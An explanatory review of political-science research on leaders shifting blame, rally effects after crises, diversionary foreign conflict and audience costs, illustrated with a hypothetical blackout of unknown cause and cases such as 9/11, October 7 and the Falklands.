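The evidence on media control is also mixed. Erdoğan's government dominates Turkish media, but people had seen the collapsed buildings for themselves, and richer and better-educated Turks reacted most strongly against his excuses. Media control should help a leader most when people can't see the evidence themselves, as in a cyberattack, and when it keeps the opposition from answering. Three other survey experiments on how politicians explain their decisions also suggest that the opposition's answer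 matters. When people heard a rival account in which the politician had a selfish motive, many found it more convincing than the politician's own.

### Why leaders keep doing it

Leaders often shift blame even though it seems to help them little. Part of the reason may be that experiments understate the benefit. Leaders can choose when to accuse someone, and sensible ones will do it only when they have a believable culprit. An experiment that assigns excuses at random could miss that advantage. This does not explain the poor results of Trump's label or Erdoğan's appeal to fate, however, since both men chose those themselves.

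Leaders may be speaking mainly to their core supporters. The evidence for this is weak so far, because conservatives in the United States turned against Trump's label and Erdoğan's supporters disliked his appeal to fate. But these experiments measured blame and approval, not donations, and an accusation could annoy some supporters while moving others to donate.

Agenda control is a more promising explanation, because an accusation can crowd out awkward questions even if it changes nobody's mind about who is to blame. Survey experiments are badly suited to detecting this, because participants usually read about the crisis before answering questions about the leader. Aytaç's finding that Erdoğan did better by changing the subject fits this explanation, although accusing a foreign rival changes the subject only partly, because it keeps the blackout in the news.

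Leaders may also misjudge the public. Their advisers and the crowds at their rallies are more loyal than the average voter, and polls about who is most to blame can give them too favorable a picture of public opinion. Russian television has long attributed bad economic news to foreign powers, which shows that somebody thought it worth doing but doesn't prove that it persuaded viewers.

Finally, some leaders believe the accusations they make. A leader who is sure that a hostile state attacked the grid may accuse it even when advisers expect to lose votes over it. Researchers can partly study what politicians believe by asking them directly. Schönhage, Bækgaard and Geys (2023) ran an experiment on how Norwegian local politicians assign credit and blame when policies turn out well or badly. Politicians win few votes by answering a researcher's questions, so their answers are probably closer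 to what they believe than their speeches are.

These explanations predict different things, and researchers could check many of them.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Core supporters | Donations and volunteering rise after an accusation, even if overall approval does not | Supporters give and volunteer no more than before |
| Agenda control | News coverage of the leader's own failures falls, even among people who doubt the accusation | Coverage of those failures holds steady or grows |
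| Misjudgment | Leaders predict larger gains than they get, and stop once they see good polling | They continue after private polls show a loss |
| Sincere belief | Private records match public statements, and leaders accuse even when it hurts them | Records show doubts, or accusations come only when they are useful |

Private polls would be especially valuable because they show what a leader expected to gain. Suppose the leader in the January blackout learned from a private poll that they would lose three points by accusing the hostile state, and did it anyway. It would then be unlikely that the leader had misjudged the voters. It would be more likely that the leader sincerely believed the accusation, but they might also have accepted the loss to keep a few large donors or to get neglected power lines off the front page.

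## The rally effect: public support after attacks and emergencies

Support for leaders sometimes jumps when a crisis begins, so a poll from an ordinary week may mislead a leader about how the public will react. The polling company Gallup measured its largest jump after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. Approval of President George W. Bush rose from 51 to 86 percent within days, according to Moore's *Bush Job Approval Reflects Record "Rally" Effect*. None of the experiments on shifting blame found a gain close to that size. But such jumps are very rare, and Israel and the United States have both recently gone to war without one.

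### Which emergencies qualify

John Mueller's 1970 study was mainly about why presidents lose popularity over time, and he treated rallies as interruptions in the decline. The table applies his three criteria for a rally to four kinds of emergency.

| Emergency | International? | Directly involves the country and its leader? | Specific, dramatic and sharply focused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attack | Yes, if the attackers are foreign | Yes | Yes |
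| Pandemic | Yes | Yes, once the government has to respond | Dramatic, but spread over months |
| Industrial accident | No, unless the damage crosses a border | The country, but often not the leader | Yes |
| Cyberattack of unknown origin | Nobody knows yet | Yes, if it disables something important | Only if people can see the damage |

The pandemic suggests that the criteria are too narrow. COVID-19 spread over months and involved no enemy army, yet many leaders gained support in its early weeks. The criteria also don't predict which qualifying events will produce a rally. North Korea and later Cambodia each seized an American ship and its crew. Both seizures seem to qualify, but Murray notes that presidential approval fell after the first and surged after the second.

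### Two explanations

Early researchers attributed rallies to patriotism. When something threatens the whole country, people think of themselves less as party supporters and more as citizens. They see the president as a symbol of the nation, so they support the president. If someone has attacked the country, people are also angry and want the commander in chief to hit back. As the threat fades, they return to judging the president as Democrats or Republicans.

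The political scientists Brody and Shapiro argued that the public rallies because it hears unusually little criticism of the president. Early in a sudden crisis, the president knows far more than anyone else, so opposition leaders keep quiet or offer vague support. Reporters usually reflect the debate among officials, so they report little criticism at first, and the public takes this as a sign that the president is doing well. Under this explanation, which researchers call opinion leadership, there is no rally if the opposition keeps criticizing the president.

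The two ship seizures are evidence against an automatic patriotic reflex, as is Baker and Oneal's finding, described by Murray, that rallies are larger when both parties support the president's policy. But opinion leadership is hard to reconcile with the Gulf War of 1991, when Americans also changed their views of Congress, the government in general and even the economy. A lack of criticism of the president's foreign policy would hardly explain those changes. The surge of loyalty to national institutions was even larger after September 11.

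Many researchers now combine the two accounts. Patriotism starts the largest rallies, and renewed criticism from the opposition helps end them. Patriotism may also cause some of the opposition's early silence, because politicians fear voters will punish them for attacking the president.

Both accounts are based on crises in which it was usually obvious who the adversary was. They lead to different predictions if nobody knows who caused the January blackout.

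If patriotism drives rallies, the leader should gain little at first. People in a city without heat or light may feel some solidarity, but they have no attacker to be angry at. Support should rise when the leader accuses the hostile state, even if the opposition objects, and fall again if engineers find that a faulty software update caused the outage.

If opinion leadership drives rallies, who caused the crisis matters much less than how the opposition behaves. Opposition politicians may stay quiet for a few days because they don't know the cause either, and the leader could then gain support without accusing anyone. Or they may immediately ask why the power lines were so old, and the leader will gain nothing. An accusation helps the leader only if it makes such questions harder to ask. If it starts an argument about the evidence, it could end a rally already under way.

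### How large rallies are and how long they last

Early studies suggested that a dramatic international event raised a president's approval by 5 to 7 percentage points, but their samples leaned toward famous events. Later researchers used independently compiled lists of crises and found smaller average gains. Murray reports several of their results. Lian and Oneal examined major American deployments of force short of combat from 1950 to 1984 and found an average change of zero. Even well-publicized deployments during a crisis added only 2 or 3 points. Oneal and Bryan found an average gain of 1.4 points across 41 crises. Baker and Oneal found a gain of about 3.5 points for militarized disputes during a crisis if the country was not already at war. Only full-scale wars, about 2 percent of their cases, consistently produced large rallies.

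Most of this research covers the United States. In *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, Seo and Horiuchi (2024) used 34,118 survey responses from around the world to estimate how 46 militarized disputes affected leaders' approval. On average, the disputes lowered it.

Large rallies do happen. Moore lists 16 gains of at least 10 points in American presidents' approval ratings between 1941 and 2001, including 12 points after Pearl Harbor, 13 after the Cuban missile crisis and 18 at the start of the Gulf War. But figures for the same event can differ widely. Gallup's list gives Jimmy Carter a gain of 13 points after the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, while *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) gives him 26. The lower figure probably measures the first jump, while the higher one measures the full rise to the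 peak.

In *I graphed every president's approval rating during "rally around the flag" events*, Morris (2026) finds that only World War II, the Gulf War and the Iraq War clearly raised a president's net approval (the share of people who approve minus the share who disapprove) by 10 points or more. Net approval makes rallies look larger than they do in the other studies, because each person who switches from disapproving to approving raises the first share and lowers the second.

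Gallup's polls on Bush show a whole rally, from before the attacks until his approval returned to where it started.

| Date of poll | Approval of Bush |
|---|---|
| Just before September 11, 2001 | 51% |
| Days after the attacks | 86% |
| September 21–22, 2001 | 90% |
| November 2–4, 2001 | 87% |
| September 20–22, 2002 | 66% |
| Late September 2003 | 50% |

Bush's rating did not drop below 85 percent until January 2002, and over the first year it fell by about six points every three months, according to Gallup's *Bush Approval Ratings One Year After the Peak*. At that pace it would have reached 51 percent around May 2003. It did not fall that far until late September, probably because the invasion of Iraq that March produced another rally. The two-year total therefore overstates how long the attacks alone kept Bush popular. The boost was still exceptionally long. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush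 Falls to Pre-9/11 Approval Rating* cites the Republican pollster Bill McInturff, who found that every earlier boost of this kind had disappeared within 46 weeks.

*Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown* describes how approval of leaders rose sharply in many countries early in the pandemic. Donald Trump gained less than many other leaders. His approval in Gallup's polls rose from 44 percent in early March 2020 to 49 percent later that month, then fell to 39 percent by early June. In Britain, people came to trust one another more and felt more united during the first wave. By September 2020, almost all such measures had returned to their earlier levels, according to British Academy research summarized in *Social Cohesion and COVID-19*.

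### Wars without a rally

On October 7, 2023, Hamas killed more than 1,100 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. Most research on the rally effect would have predicted a surge of support for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. During a smaller war in Gaza in 2014, his approval had doubled to about two-thirds.

For *United or Divided?*, Feinstein and Ben-David (2026) surveyed Jewish Israelis that spring and questioned the same people again in October and December. Nearly all of them supported the airstrikes on Gaza, and most supported the ground assault. But only about a third were even somewhat satisfied with Netanyahu, not significantly different from the share in the spring. Trust in him and his government did not rise either.

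People who were angrier at Hamas were more likely to support the war, but not more likely to support Netanyahu. His ratings depended on whom people blamed for leaving Israel exposed. Earlier that year, his government had tried to weaken the Supreme Court, which set off the largest protests in Israel's history. Opponents of the plan tended to blame the government for the attack, while supporters tended to blame the protesters for making the country look weak.

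Feinstein and Ben-David used opinions of the court plan recorded before the attack, so the attack cannot have shaped those opinions. A long-standing dislike of Netanyahu could still explain both the opposition to his plan and the blame. But dislike alone does not easily explain why he gained no support, since 67 percent of respondents in October placed themselves on the political right.

Both explanations of rallies have trouble with this case because they give too little weight to blame for failing to prevent an attack. People were angry at a foreign enemy, and nearly all political leaders outside the Arab parties called for decisive military action. But opposition leaders can support a war without defending the prime minister who failed to prevent the attack.

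The American cases of 2025 and 2026 differ because many people doubted that force was necessary. After the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Trump's average approval stopped falling and held at around 44 percent for a few months, but it did not rise. It fell from 41 percent just before the United States and Israel launched a full-scale attack on Iran on February 28, 2026, to 39 percent by April 7. Ramsay and Gallagher caution that nobody can neatly isolate the effect of the war, because Trump was doing other unpopular things at the time, such as imposing major tariffs.

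Support for the war itself was also weak from the start. The public was evenly split in the most favorable early poll, and about four in ten supported the war in most others. Only 25 percent of Americans accepted the government's claim that Iran was an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *The Political Consequences of the Iran War*. By August, support had fallen to 31 percent, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump approval at record low*.

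Georgetown University's *Does U.S. Public Opinion Support President Trump on the War in Iran?* contrasts the Iran war with the 1991 Gulf War, before which the first President Bush spent months building a coalition and preparing the public for a difficult fight. Trump skipped that work, and a leader who accused a foreign state on the night of a blackout would not have time for it.

### Whether outside threats still unite a divided public

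Some commentators hope that a dangerous rival would bring Americans back together. Myrick tested this idea in three ways in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*

She first used software to measure how differently Republicans and Democrats in Congress spoke about foreign adversaries. In the past, the parties sounded more alike during a crisis with the adversary they were discussing, but they no longer do.

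She then compared how the two parties' supporters rated the president in 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012. The gap between their ratings narrowed slightly during security crises. By the next survey, usually a week or two later, half of that narrowing had disappeared, and the rest could have been due to chance. Elections and divisions in Congress explained far more of the gap than foreign crises did.

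Her third test was an experiment with 2,500 American adults in June 2019. Most of them read a short report on threats from China, including its ability to disrupt electric grids with cyberattacks. Some versions credited the report to nonpartisan experts, and others to the Trump administration. The gap between Republicans and Democrats over how threatening China was shrank by about two-thirds among people who read the experts' version, compared with people who read no report. It doubled among those who read the administration's version. Neither version made people noticeably warmer toward the other party.

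A later experiment on the threat from China, *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*, also found no measurable change in hostility between the parties, but it disputes the more pessimistic view that new threats will divide Americans further.

Myrick's results, like those of the cyberattack experiments, suggest that the messenger matters a great deal. If so, a leader who wants a rally after the January blackout could divide the public by accusing the hostile state at once, but if the engineers speak first, they might name a different cause.

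### Whether a rally needs a foreign culprit

A rally can happen without a foreign attack. Seven of the 16 large rallies on Gallup's list followed hopes of peace, such as a truce or a halt to bombing. The third-largest rally, a 16-point gain for Richard Nixon, followed the Vietnam peace agreement of 1973. Two others came when Bill Clinton faced a sex scandal and then impeachment. The early pandemic is the closest comparison to a blackout of unknown cause, because leaders gained support while people faced a shared danger that no foreign army had inflicted.

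A shared emergency is not enough to rally support either. *The early COVID-19 pandemic and democratic attitudes* describes research in which voters punish leaders for droughts, shark attacks and losses by college sports teams. Some of the researchers argue that voters do this mainly when somebody connects the event to the leader for them, as newspapers and political cartoons did when they linked the 1916 shark attacks to President Woodrow Wilson.

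Public support after a crisis probably depends most on whether people hold the leader responsible. A foreign culprit can draw away some of the blame, but this did not protect Netanyahu after the October 7 attack, even though it was clear who had carried it out. Many leaders did not need a culprit early in the pandemic, because people saw them trying to protect the country from a threat the leaders had not caused.

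The leader in the January blackout might therefore gain some support just by opening shelters and restoring power. Accusing the hostile state could add more by making people angry, and Gallup's two largest rallies followed an attack by foreigners and a war against a foreign army. But the accusation could also reduce support by turning a shared emergency into a party dispute. The studies behind the averages above cover international crises and uses of force, so we cannot tell from them how much an accusation would add after a blackout.

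### Whether a rally is worth engineering

Baker and Oneal concluded that a president cannot expect a rally of more than 5 points even in the best circumstances, and that this is too little to justify reckless behavior. Murray agrees that leaders have little reason to create crises for political gain. Small crises bring small and unreliable rallies, while a war brings a larger one but can also turn the public against the leader. Even a quick victory may not help for long. The first President Bush reached 89 percent approval after the Gulf War but lost the next election.

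This is a strong argument against starting a conflict to win votes, but a weaker one against making an accusation. The leader in the January blackout did not create the crisis, and accusing a foreign state is less risky at first than attacking it. The averages also include many deployments that few people noticed, whereas everyone notices a blackout. In a close election, 3 points could decide who wins.

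Timing is the larger problem. Murray describes research by Colaresi suggesting that the public is less likely to rally when a leader has an obvious political motive, such as an approaching election. The election in this case is about 17 weeks away, and of the 15 large rallies Moore lists before September 11, only seven lasted that long.

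## Diversionary conflict: whether leaders start foreign disputes to escape trouble at home

A small, short rally in public support is a poor reason to start a foreign dispute, unless the leader expects to lose office anyway. The diversionary theory of war is about leaders in that position. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, uses the political scientist Jack Levy's definition of diversion, which is the use of force for domestic political purposes. The idea is much older, and Powell quotes Shakespeare's Henry IV, who advises his son to "busy giddy minds with foreign quarrels".

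According to the theory, trouble at home makes a leader more likely to start or escalate a foreign dispute. An unpopular leader going to war is not enough to confirm this, because unpopular leaders also have real quarrels with other countries. A failed war does not refute it either, since the leader may have expected the war to succeed.

### Uniting the public or gambling on a victory

A foreign dispute could save a leader in two ways. One is the rally effect, which requires an enemy that the public already dislikes and will unite against. The leader doesn't need to beat that enemy, at least at first.

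The other is to win, and so convince a doubtful public that the leader is competent. Political scientists call this "gambling for resurrection". *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) analyzed it as a principal-agent problem, in which someone acts on behalf of others but has different interests and better information. Here, voters leave decisions about foreign intervention to a leader who knows far more about it than they do. Voters care about how the country fares, while the leader also cares about staying in office.

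Some invented numbers show how far apart those interests can be. Suppose that a leader has a 20 percent chance of keeping office. Winning a dispute would raise it to 70 percent, and losing would cut it to 5 percent. If the country has a 35 percent chance of winning, the leader's chance of keeping office becomes

(0.35 × 0.70) + (0.65 × 0.05) ≈ 28 percent.

That is better than 20, so the leader accepts the dispute. Suppose the public gains 10 points from a win and loses 20 from a defeat. On average, the public loses 9.5 points from the dispute, so a public that knew the odds would refuse it.

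| Who decides | Without a dispute | After a win | After a defeat | Chance of winning needed to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader likely to lose office | 20% chance of keeping office | 70% | 5% | More than 23% |
| Secure leader | 60% chance of keeping office | 90% | 5% | More than 65% |
| Public | 0 points | +10 points | −20 points | More than 67% |

The secure leader wants almost the same odds of victory as the public, but the leader likely to lose office accepts much worse ones, because a defeat lowers that leader's chance of staying in office by only 15 percentage points while a victory raises it by 50. This calculation leaves out the extra damage to the country.

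Real disputes can help or hurt a leader politically. *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) contrasts two prime ministers. Menachem Begin of Israel ordered an airstrike on an Iraqi nuclear facility three weeks before the 1981 election, and his party finished about 10,000 votes ahead of its nearest competitor. Anthony Eden of Britain joined the attempt to retake the Suez Canal in 1956 and resigned after it failed.

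### Whom troubled leaders confront

Haynes (2017), in *Diversionary conflict*, tested whether leaders start foreign disputes to rally the public or to look competent, using the different opponents each motive predicts. A leader who wants a rally would be expected to pick a familiar enemy, while one who wants to look competent would be expected to pick a strong opponent, because beating a weak one proves little.

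The study combined records of which states initiated conflicts with records of riots, strikes and demonstrations. If leaders wanted a rally, unrest should have made them more likely to confront long-standing rivals, neighbors and states with opposing geopolitical interests. Peace Science Digest's *The House Is On Fire, Should We Go To War?* reports that leaders facing unrest instead tended to avoid traditional rivals, and that their targets were more geopolitically compatible and slightly more distant. But unrest did make them more likely to confront more powerful states, which fits the gambling explanation.

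*Diversion for All?* (Crisher and Souva, 2016) found a similar result for 1946 to 2000. Domestic problems made weak states more likely to attack strong ones but had little effect on whether strong states attacked weak ones.

This pattern has another possible explanation. Powerful states often criticize crackdowns in weaker countries, and some support the protesters. Unrest could then lead to a dispute with a powerful state even if the leader wasn't gambling on one.

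Haynes's results also do not show whether troubled leaders avoid their rivals or the rivals avoid them. A troubled leader may think that a rival is too well prepared for a fight. Or the rival may see that the leader needs a fight and take care not to provide an excuse, which political scientists call strategic conflict avoidance. In that case, the leader would have fewer disputes to exploit when they would be most useful, and a researcher counting disputes would find no sign of diversion.

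In the January blackout, the hostile state could keep its fishing boats in port until after the election, so the leader would have no incident at sea to escalate. But the leader could still blame that state for the blackout. A cautious rival can therefore make diversion by force harder without doing much to prevent accusations about past events.

### Why the studies disagree

Most researchers have measured domestic trouble by inflation, unemployment or approval ratings, and checked whether leaders then used force abroad. Their results conflict even for the United States, the country they have studied most. *Domestic Determinants of the US-Iran Rivalry* lists several studies that found little connection between domestic conditions and American foreign policy. One explanation is that presidents already in trouble are unwilling to risk losing more support.

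Studies of elections also disagree. Valenzuela Correa and Smith describe research by Russett and by Wang in which American presidents were more likely to use force in presidential election years. Hess and Orphanides found the greatest risk when an election coincided with a weak economy. But Gaubatz found that wars tend to occur early in an electoral term. These findings may be compatible, because a limited airstrike can be over before the vote, while a war started just before an election may be going badly when people cast their ballots.

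The type of government also matters. Valenzuela Correa and Smith examined disputes involving 178 countries between 1840 and 2014. New leaders of democracies and autocracies were about equally unlikely to enter a dispute. Over time in office, democratic leaders became slightly less likely to do so and autocrats became more likely. The paper's explanation is that autocrats gradually replace supporters they distrust. Those who remain expect to keep receiving favors, so they stay loyal even after a defeat, as Saddam Hussein's did after a coalition drove him out of Kuwait in 1991. Autocrats who start disputes for this reason do so because they are secure at home, which is the opposite of what the diversionary theory predicts.

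There are other reasons for the confusion:

- Cause can run in both directions, because a foreign dispute can raise prices or bring protesters into the streets.
- An average over all countries can hide an effect that exists only when weak states face strong ones.
- Leaders need an opportunity. *Contentious Issues as Opportunities for Diversionary Behavior* points out that most studies compare the start of a militarized dispute or crisis with its absence, and ignore everything that states do in between.

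In *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?*, Alkon and Logan (2025) used a survey experiment to test whether discontent over the coronavirus or a slowing economy changed what Chinese citizens wanted from foreign policy. They found no effect in hundreds of versions of the analysis. This counts against the idea that an unhappy public pushes its leaders toward aggression. It is weaker evidence against gambling for resurrection, because a leader making that gamble needs to impress people afterward, even if they didn't want a dispute beforehand.

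### Other ways out of trouble

Leaders facing unrest can offer political reforms, spend money or send in the police instead of starting a foreign dispute. If some do, the link between unrest and foreign conflict will look weak even if unrest does lead other leaders to start disputes. *Diversionary War* (Oakes 2012) therefore studies force alongside these alternatives. Its cases include the Falklands and President James Buchanan's decision to send troops to Mormon Utah in 1857. It concludes that diversionary conflict is at best an ineffectual way to manage unrest. According to a review quoted by the publisher, Oakes found that conflicts short of war were counterproductive.

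A leader might still choose a bad strategy, particularly if the government can't afford the better ones. The gamble above is also a bad strategy by most standards, since it fails more often than it succeeds.

Economic sanctions are a less dangerous way to confront another state. *The Consequences of Electoral Uncertainty in Foreign Policy-Making* linked public opinion data to threats, uses of force and sanctions, and found strong evidence that popular incumbents avoid risky actions as an election approaches, while unpopular ones take more risks. The secure and desperate leaders in the table would differ in the same way.

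Leaders may also turn on a group at home. The political scientists Jaroslav Tir and Michael Jasinski have extended the diversionary theory to governments that target ethnic minorities.

### The Falklands and Cyprus

Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in April 1982 is the standard example of a diversionary war. An unpopular military junta invaded the British-held islands, which most Argentines considered theirs, days after a large demonstration against the government. In *The Limits of Diversion*, Fravel (2010) chose this invasion and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus as "most likely" cases, which diversionary theory should explain easily if it explains any, but found surprisingly little support for the theory in either.

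Turkey invaded Cyprus in July 1974, five days after a coup backed by Greece's military government threatened to unite the island with Greece. The coup gave Turkish leaders a reason to act that week regardless of Turkish politics, so diversion is not the only plausible explanation for the invasion.

The evidence on the Falklands has grown since Fravel wrote. After the war, an official commission questioned Argentina's leaders and commanders in secret and under oath, and the government declassified the records in 2012. Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino used those records to challenge the usual account in *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?* (2019).

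Argentina's junta formally decided to prepare the Falklands invasion on January 5, 1982, and three senior naval officers testified that the decision to invade dated from late December. General Leopoldo Galtieri had just become president and faced no unrest. The landing was set for May 15, but the junta moved it up to April 2 because of a confrontation with Britain on another island, South Georgia, according to Schenoni and colleagues.

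The armed forces had also behaved aggressively when the regime was popular. In December 1978, a few months after Argentina won the soccer World Cup, they launched an operation to seize islands disputed with Chile. A storm stopped the fleet, and the Pope then mediated.

Schenoni and colleagues add that the junta had no plan to sell the invasion to the public. The interior minister learned of the invasion a few hours beforehand, when he came to brief Galtieri about trade unions, and the economy minister learned of it after the landing. This evidence is weaker than the dates, because a government planning a surprise attack has good reason not to tell its ministers.

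The witnesses also had a motive to deny the diversionary account, since officers who had lost a war would rather say they had fought for a national cause than for popularity. But they would have had trouble inventing the planning documents from January, which are the strongest evidence against that account.

Some scholars still defend that account. In *Diversionary War and Argentina's Invasion of the Falkland Islands*, Oakes (2006) argued that researchers should look beyond a direct link between unrest and force. Scholars dispute whether the junta could still have relied on repression. Schenoni and colleagues say it could, because it had put down the March 30 demonstration. A defender of the account could also reply that the economy had been stagnating for years, so the junta was in trouble well before the protests grew.

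The answer depends partly on the definition of diversionary conflict. Schenoni and colleagues cite research suggesting that Galtieri accepted the navy's invasion plan in return for its support for his presidency. If so, he used force for a domestic political purpose, which meets Levy's definition, although he was trying to satisfy admirals rather than distract voters.

Schenoni and colleagues think the junta was trying to recover a loss. They rely on prospect theory, which holds that people take larger risks to undo a loss than to make an equal gain. Argentina was declining relative to its neighbors, and its leaders saw the islands as stolen territory. At least six intelligence reports from 1979 to 1981 had warned of a sizable British military response, so the junta knew it was taking on a strong opponent.

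This case also shows how statistical studies can mistake a government's motives. A researcher working from a dataset would count an unpopular government's attack on a more powerful state as a gamble for resurrection. The records suggest that the junta took the risk to gain the islands, and would have done so even if it had been more popular.

### Territory and wars already under way

Tir defended the theory in 2010, arguing that people are unusually attached to land, so an embattled leader should expect the most support from a dispute over territory. Studies that combine territorial disputes with disputes over trade or shipping could miss the effect. Tir reported evidence of diversion in territorial conflicts, but states also want land for its own sake, as the Falklands case shows.

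The most detailed recent evidence comes from eastern Ukraine, where Russia backed separatist forces before its full-scale invasion in February 2022. *Diversionary Escalation* (Ayers, Blair and colleagues, 2026) compares about 1.8 million ceasefire violations, recorded by international monitors from 2015 to 2022, with opposition protests inside Russia. Separatist violence rose after periods of heightened protest (Harris School of Public Policy, *Protest Proxy War How Domestic Unrest Can Serve Diversionary Purposes*, 2026). Russian television, radio and newspapers also became more hostile to Ukraine.

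Starting a war is rare and expensive. Escalating an existing one through a proxy force costs less, and the government can deny ordering it. Most earlier studies looked for the start of a dispute, so they would have missed this kind of escalation. Putin's government used repression, propaganda and escalation together, according to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, which complicates the idea that leaders use one in place of another.

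The timing does not show who ordered the attacks, and some other event could have provoked both the protests and the fighting. Still, many incidents recorded day by day are much better evidence than one war that began when a president was in trouble at home. But these incidents involve a single government in a conflict already under way, so they provide little evidence about whether a leader would start one.

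### Diversion by words

Reilly (2025) observes that research on diversion still focuses on democracies and on war. A leader who only wants to distract the public has less risky options than war, and evidence about war doesn't reliably show how often leaders use them.

Using force abroad can end in defeat, deaths and removal from office, so only a desperate leader has much reason to gamble on it. A hostile speech might move a leader's chance of keeping office by 2 or 3 percentage points in either direction, a risk that even a secure leader can take. If troubled leaders rarely start wars, the danger of war may be why, and the rarity of such wars is then weak evidence of whether these leaders make accusations.

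Verbal diversion also changes the likely targets. Leaders can criticize a rival fairly safely, whereas attacking it is dangerous because it may be ready to fight. But criticizing a rival does not defeat it, so verbal diversion gives leaders little chance to prove their competence and has to work mainly through unity or distraction.

*Diversionary cheap talk* (Carter 2020) used events extracted from newspaper articles to study how American presidents spoke about foreign countries between 1945 and 2010. Presidents criticized other nations more when the "misery index", the sum of unemployment and inflation, was high. They aimed this criticism at historical rivals, although Haynes found that leaders in trouble at home avoided conflict with such states. Democratic presidents did this most. Carter argues that voters outside their core support like a tough foreign policy but already expect one from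 Republicans.

Amarasinghe (2021), in *Diverting Domestic Turmoil*, found that turmoil at home made governments more aggressive abroad, mostly in words. The study covered 190 countries month by month from 1997 to 2014, using a database of events reported in the media. It measured turmoil as the share of reported domestic actions toward a government that were strongly hostile. To separate cause from effect, Amarasinghe looked at turmoil resulting from national soccer losses to closely ranked teams. These losses tended to increase turmoil and are largely a matter of luck.

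This method works only if a soccer loss affects foreign statements solely through turmoil at home. A loss to a neighbor might also prompt insults directly. But if the result is right, it comes closer than most to showing that domestic turmoil causes hostility toward other countries.

Amarasinghe found that governments mostly directed hostile words at weak countries that shared their region, religion or language, whereas the American presidents in Carter's study targeted rivals. American power may explain the difference, since a US president can insult almost any country at little risk, while the leader of a small state has to be more careful. The countries targeted in Amarasinghe's study generally did not respond, and the hostile words did not reduce turmoil at home.

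Research on social media has similar findings, although much of it concerns changing the subject. The Hertie School's *Social media and social unrest* describes a study of world leaders' posts from 2012 to 2016. The study found that during protests, strikes and riots, leaders posted more, and more often about foreign policy, especially in democracies. Posts about foreign policy need not be hostile. For example, during a general strike in September 2018, Argentina's president, Mauricio Macri, posted pictures of his meetings with foreign dignitaries at the United Nations.

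Donald Trump's posts are the most closely studied case. In *Distracting from the Epstein files?*, Peterson (2025) measured how much Trump's Truth Social posts differed from his recent ones when Fox News increased its coverage of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. When coverage rose by one standard deviation, the novelty of the posts rose by 0.28 standard deviations over four days. Coverage on CNN and MSNBC had no clear effect, which suggests that Trump was responding to the channel his supporters watch. Future coverage did not predict present novelty, so the posts probably did not cause the coverage, but Peterson cannot rule out that other events affected both.

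Many of the posts from that period were not about foreign rivals. Trump accused former president Barack Obama of treason and talked about revoking the comedian Rosie O'Donnell's citizenship. A leader with many domestic enemies may not need a foreign dispute to distract the public.

Peterson also describes an earlier study by Lewandowsky and colleagues, which found that Trump tweeted more about jobs, China and immigration after heavy coverage of the Mueller investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Coverage of the investigation then fell. This supports the agenda-control explanation for why leaders shift blame.

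Argentina's current president, Javier Milei, has made remarks about the Falklands, which the country's junta once invaded. The Telegraph's *In the world's southernmost city, Milei eyes a far greater prize* (2026) quotes Mitchell Reiss, a former American diplomat, as saying that the remarks were partly meant to "galvanise domestic support". That is one observer's opinion of Milei's motive, and few people would expect the remarks to start a war.

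None of these studies isolates leaders' public accusations that a foreign actor caused a particular harm. Carter counts many kinds of criticism, and Amarasinghe's measure combines accusations with demands and threats. But the coding scheme behind Amarasinghe's database has a separate category for accusations, so researchers could check whether governments make more of them when they are in trouble at home.

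## Audience costs: why an accusation is hard to withdraw

Leaders can easily accuse a foreign rival, but withdrawing the accusation can hurt them politically. Political scientists have studied this kind of harm mostly in cases where leaders back down from public threats, and they call it an audience cost. They disagree about how often it matters in real crises, and an accusation resembles a threat only in some ways.

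### Fearon's argument

The theory comes from James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which models an international crisis as a war of attrition. At each moment, both leaders choose whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

Backing down also has a price that doesn't depend on what anyone has said, because the leader gives up whatever the dispute was about. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, stress that Fearon kept this price separate from the audience cost. In simplified form, a leader backs down if

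C + A < F,

where C is the price of conceding the issue, A is the audience cost and F is the expected cost of carrying out the threat.

Suppose the leader in the January blackout has given the hostile state until Friday to hand over the hackers or lose access to the country's ports. By Friday, it has handed over nobody. If the leader closes the ports, prices will rise and the leader will lose 6 points of support at the election (F). Letting the hackers go unpunished would lose the leader 2 points, whether or not there had been a threat (C). If dropping the deadline loses another 3 points (A), backing down loses 5 in all, and the leader backs down. But if the leader has repeated the deadline on television every night and sent patrol boats to the harbor mouths, A might be 5. Backing down would then lose 7 points, more than closing the ports would, so the leader closes them.

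Fearon argued that audience costs affect a crisis in two ways. They make threats more believable, because a leader who never meant to close the ports would be reluctant to risk the penalty. They can also lock a leader in, so that someone who would have let the matter drop at the start of the week prefers to act by Friday. If the hostile state sees that, it may hand over the hackers. But its own leader may have sworn in public never to surrender a citizen. If both leaders lock themselves in before learning how far the other will go, they can end up at war over something neither at first thought worth fighting for.

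Public statements can also make a compromise harder for the other side to accept. *A Preference for War* (Trager 2024) finds that people judge settlements partly by whether they seem fair, so leaders are sometimes most popular when they split a disputed good evenly. But when a foreign leader uses bellicose language, the same compromise seems imposed.

*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) concludes that larger audience costs would bring more peace worldwide. The paper estimates that higher costs encourage a country to start disputes, because it can expect its opponent to give way, but also discourage opponents from starting disputes with that country.

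### How an accusation becomes a threat

A bare accusation commits the leader to nothing, but it usually turns into a commitment in stages:

1. The leader names a culprit.
2. Voters, newspapers and opposition politicians ask how the leader will punish it.
3. The leader promises a response.
4. The leader says what the response will be and when it will come.

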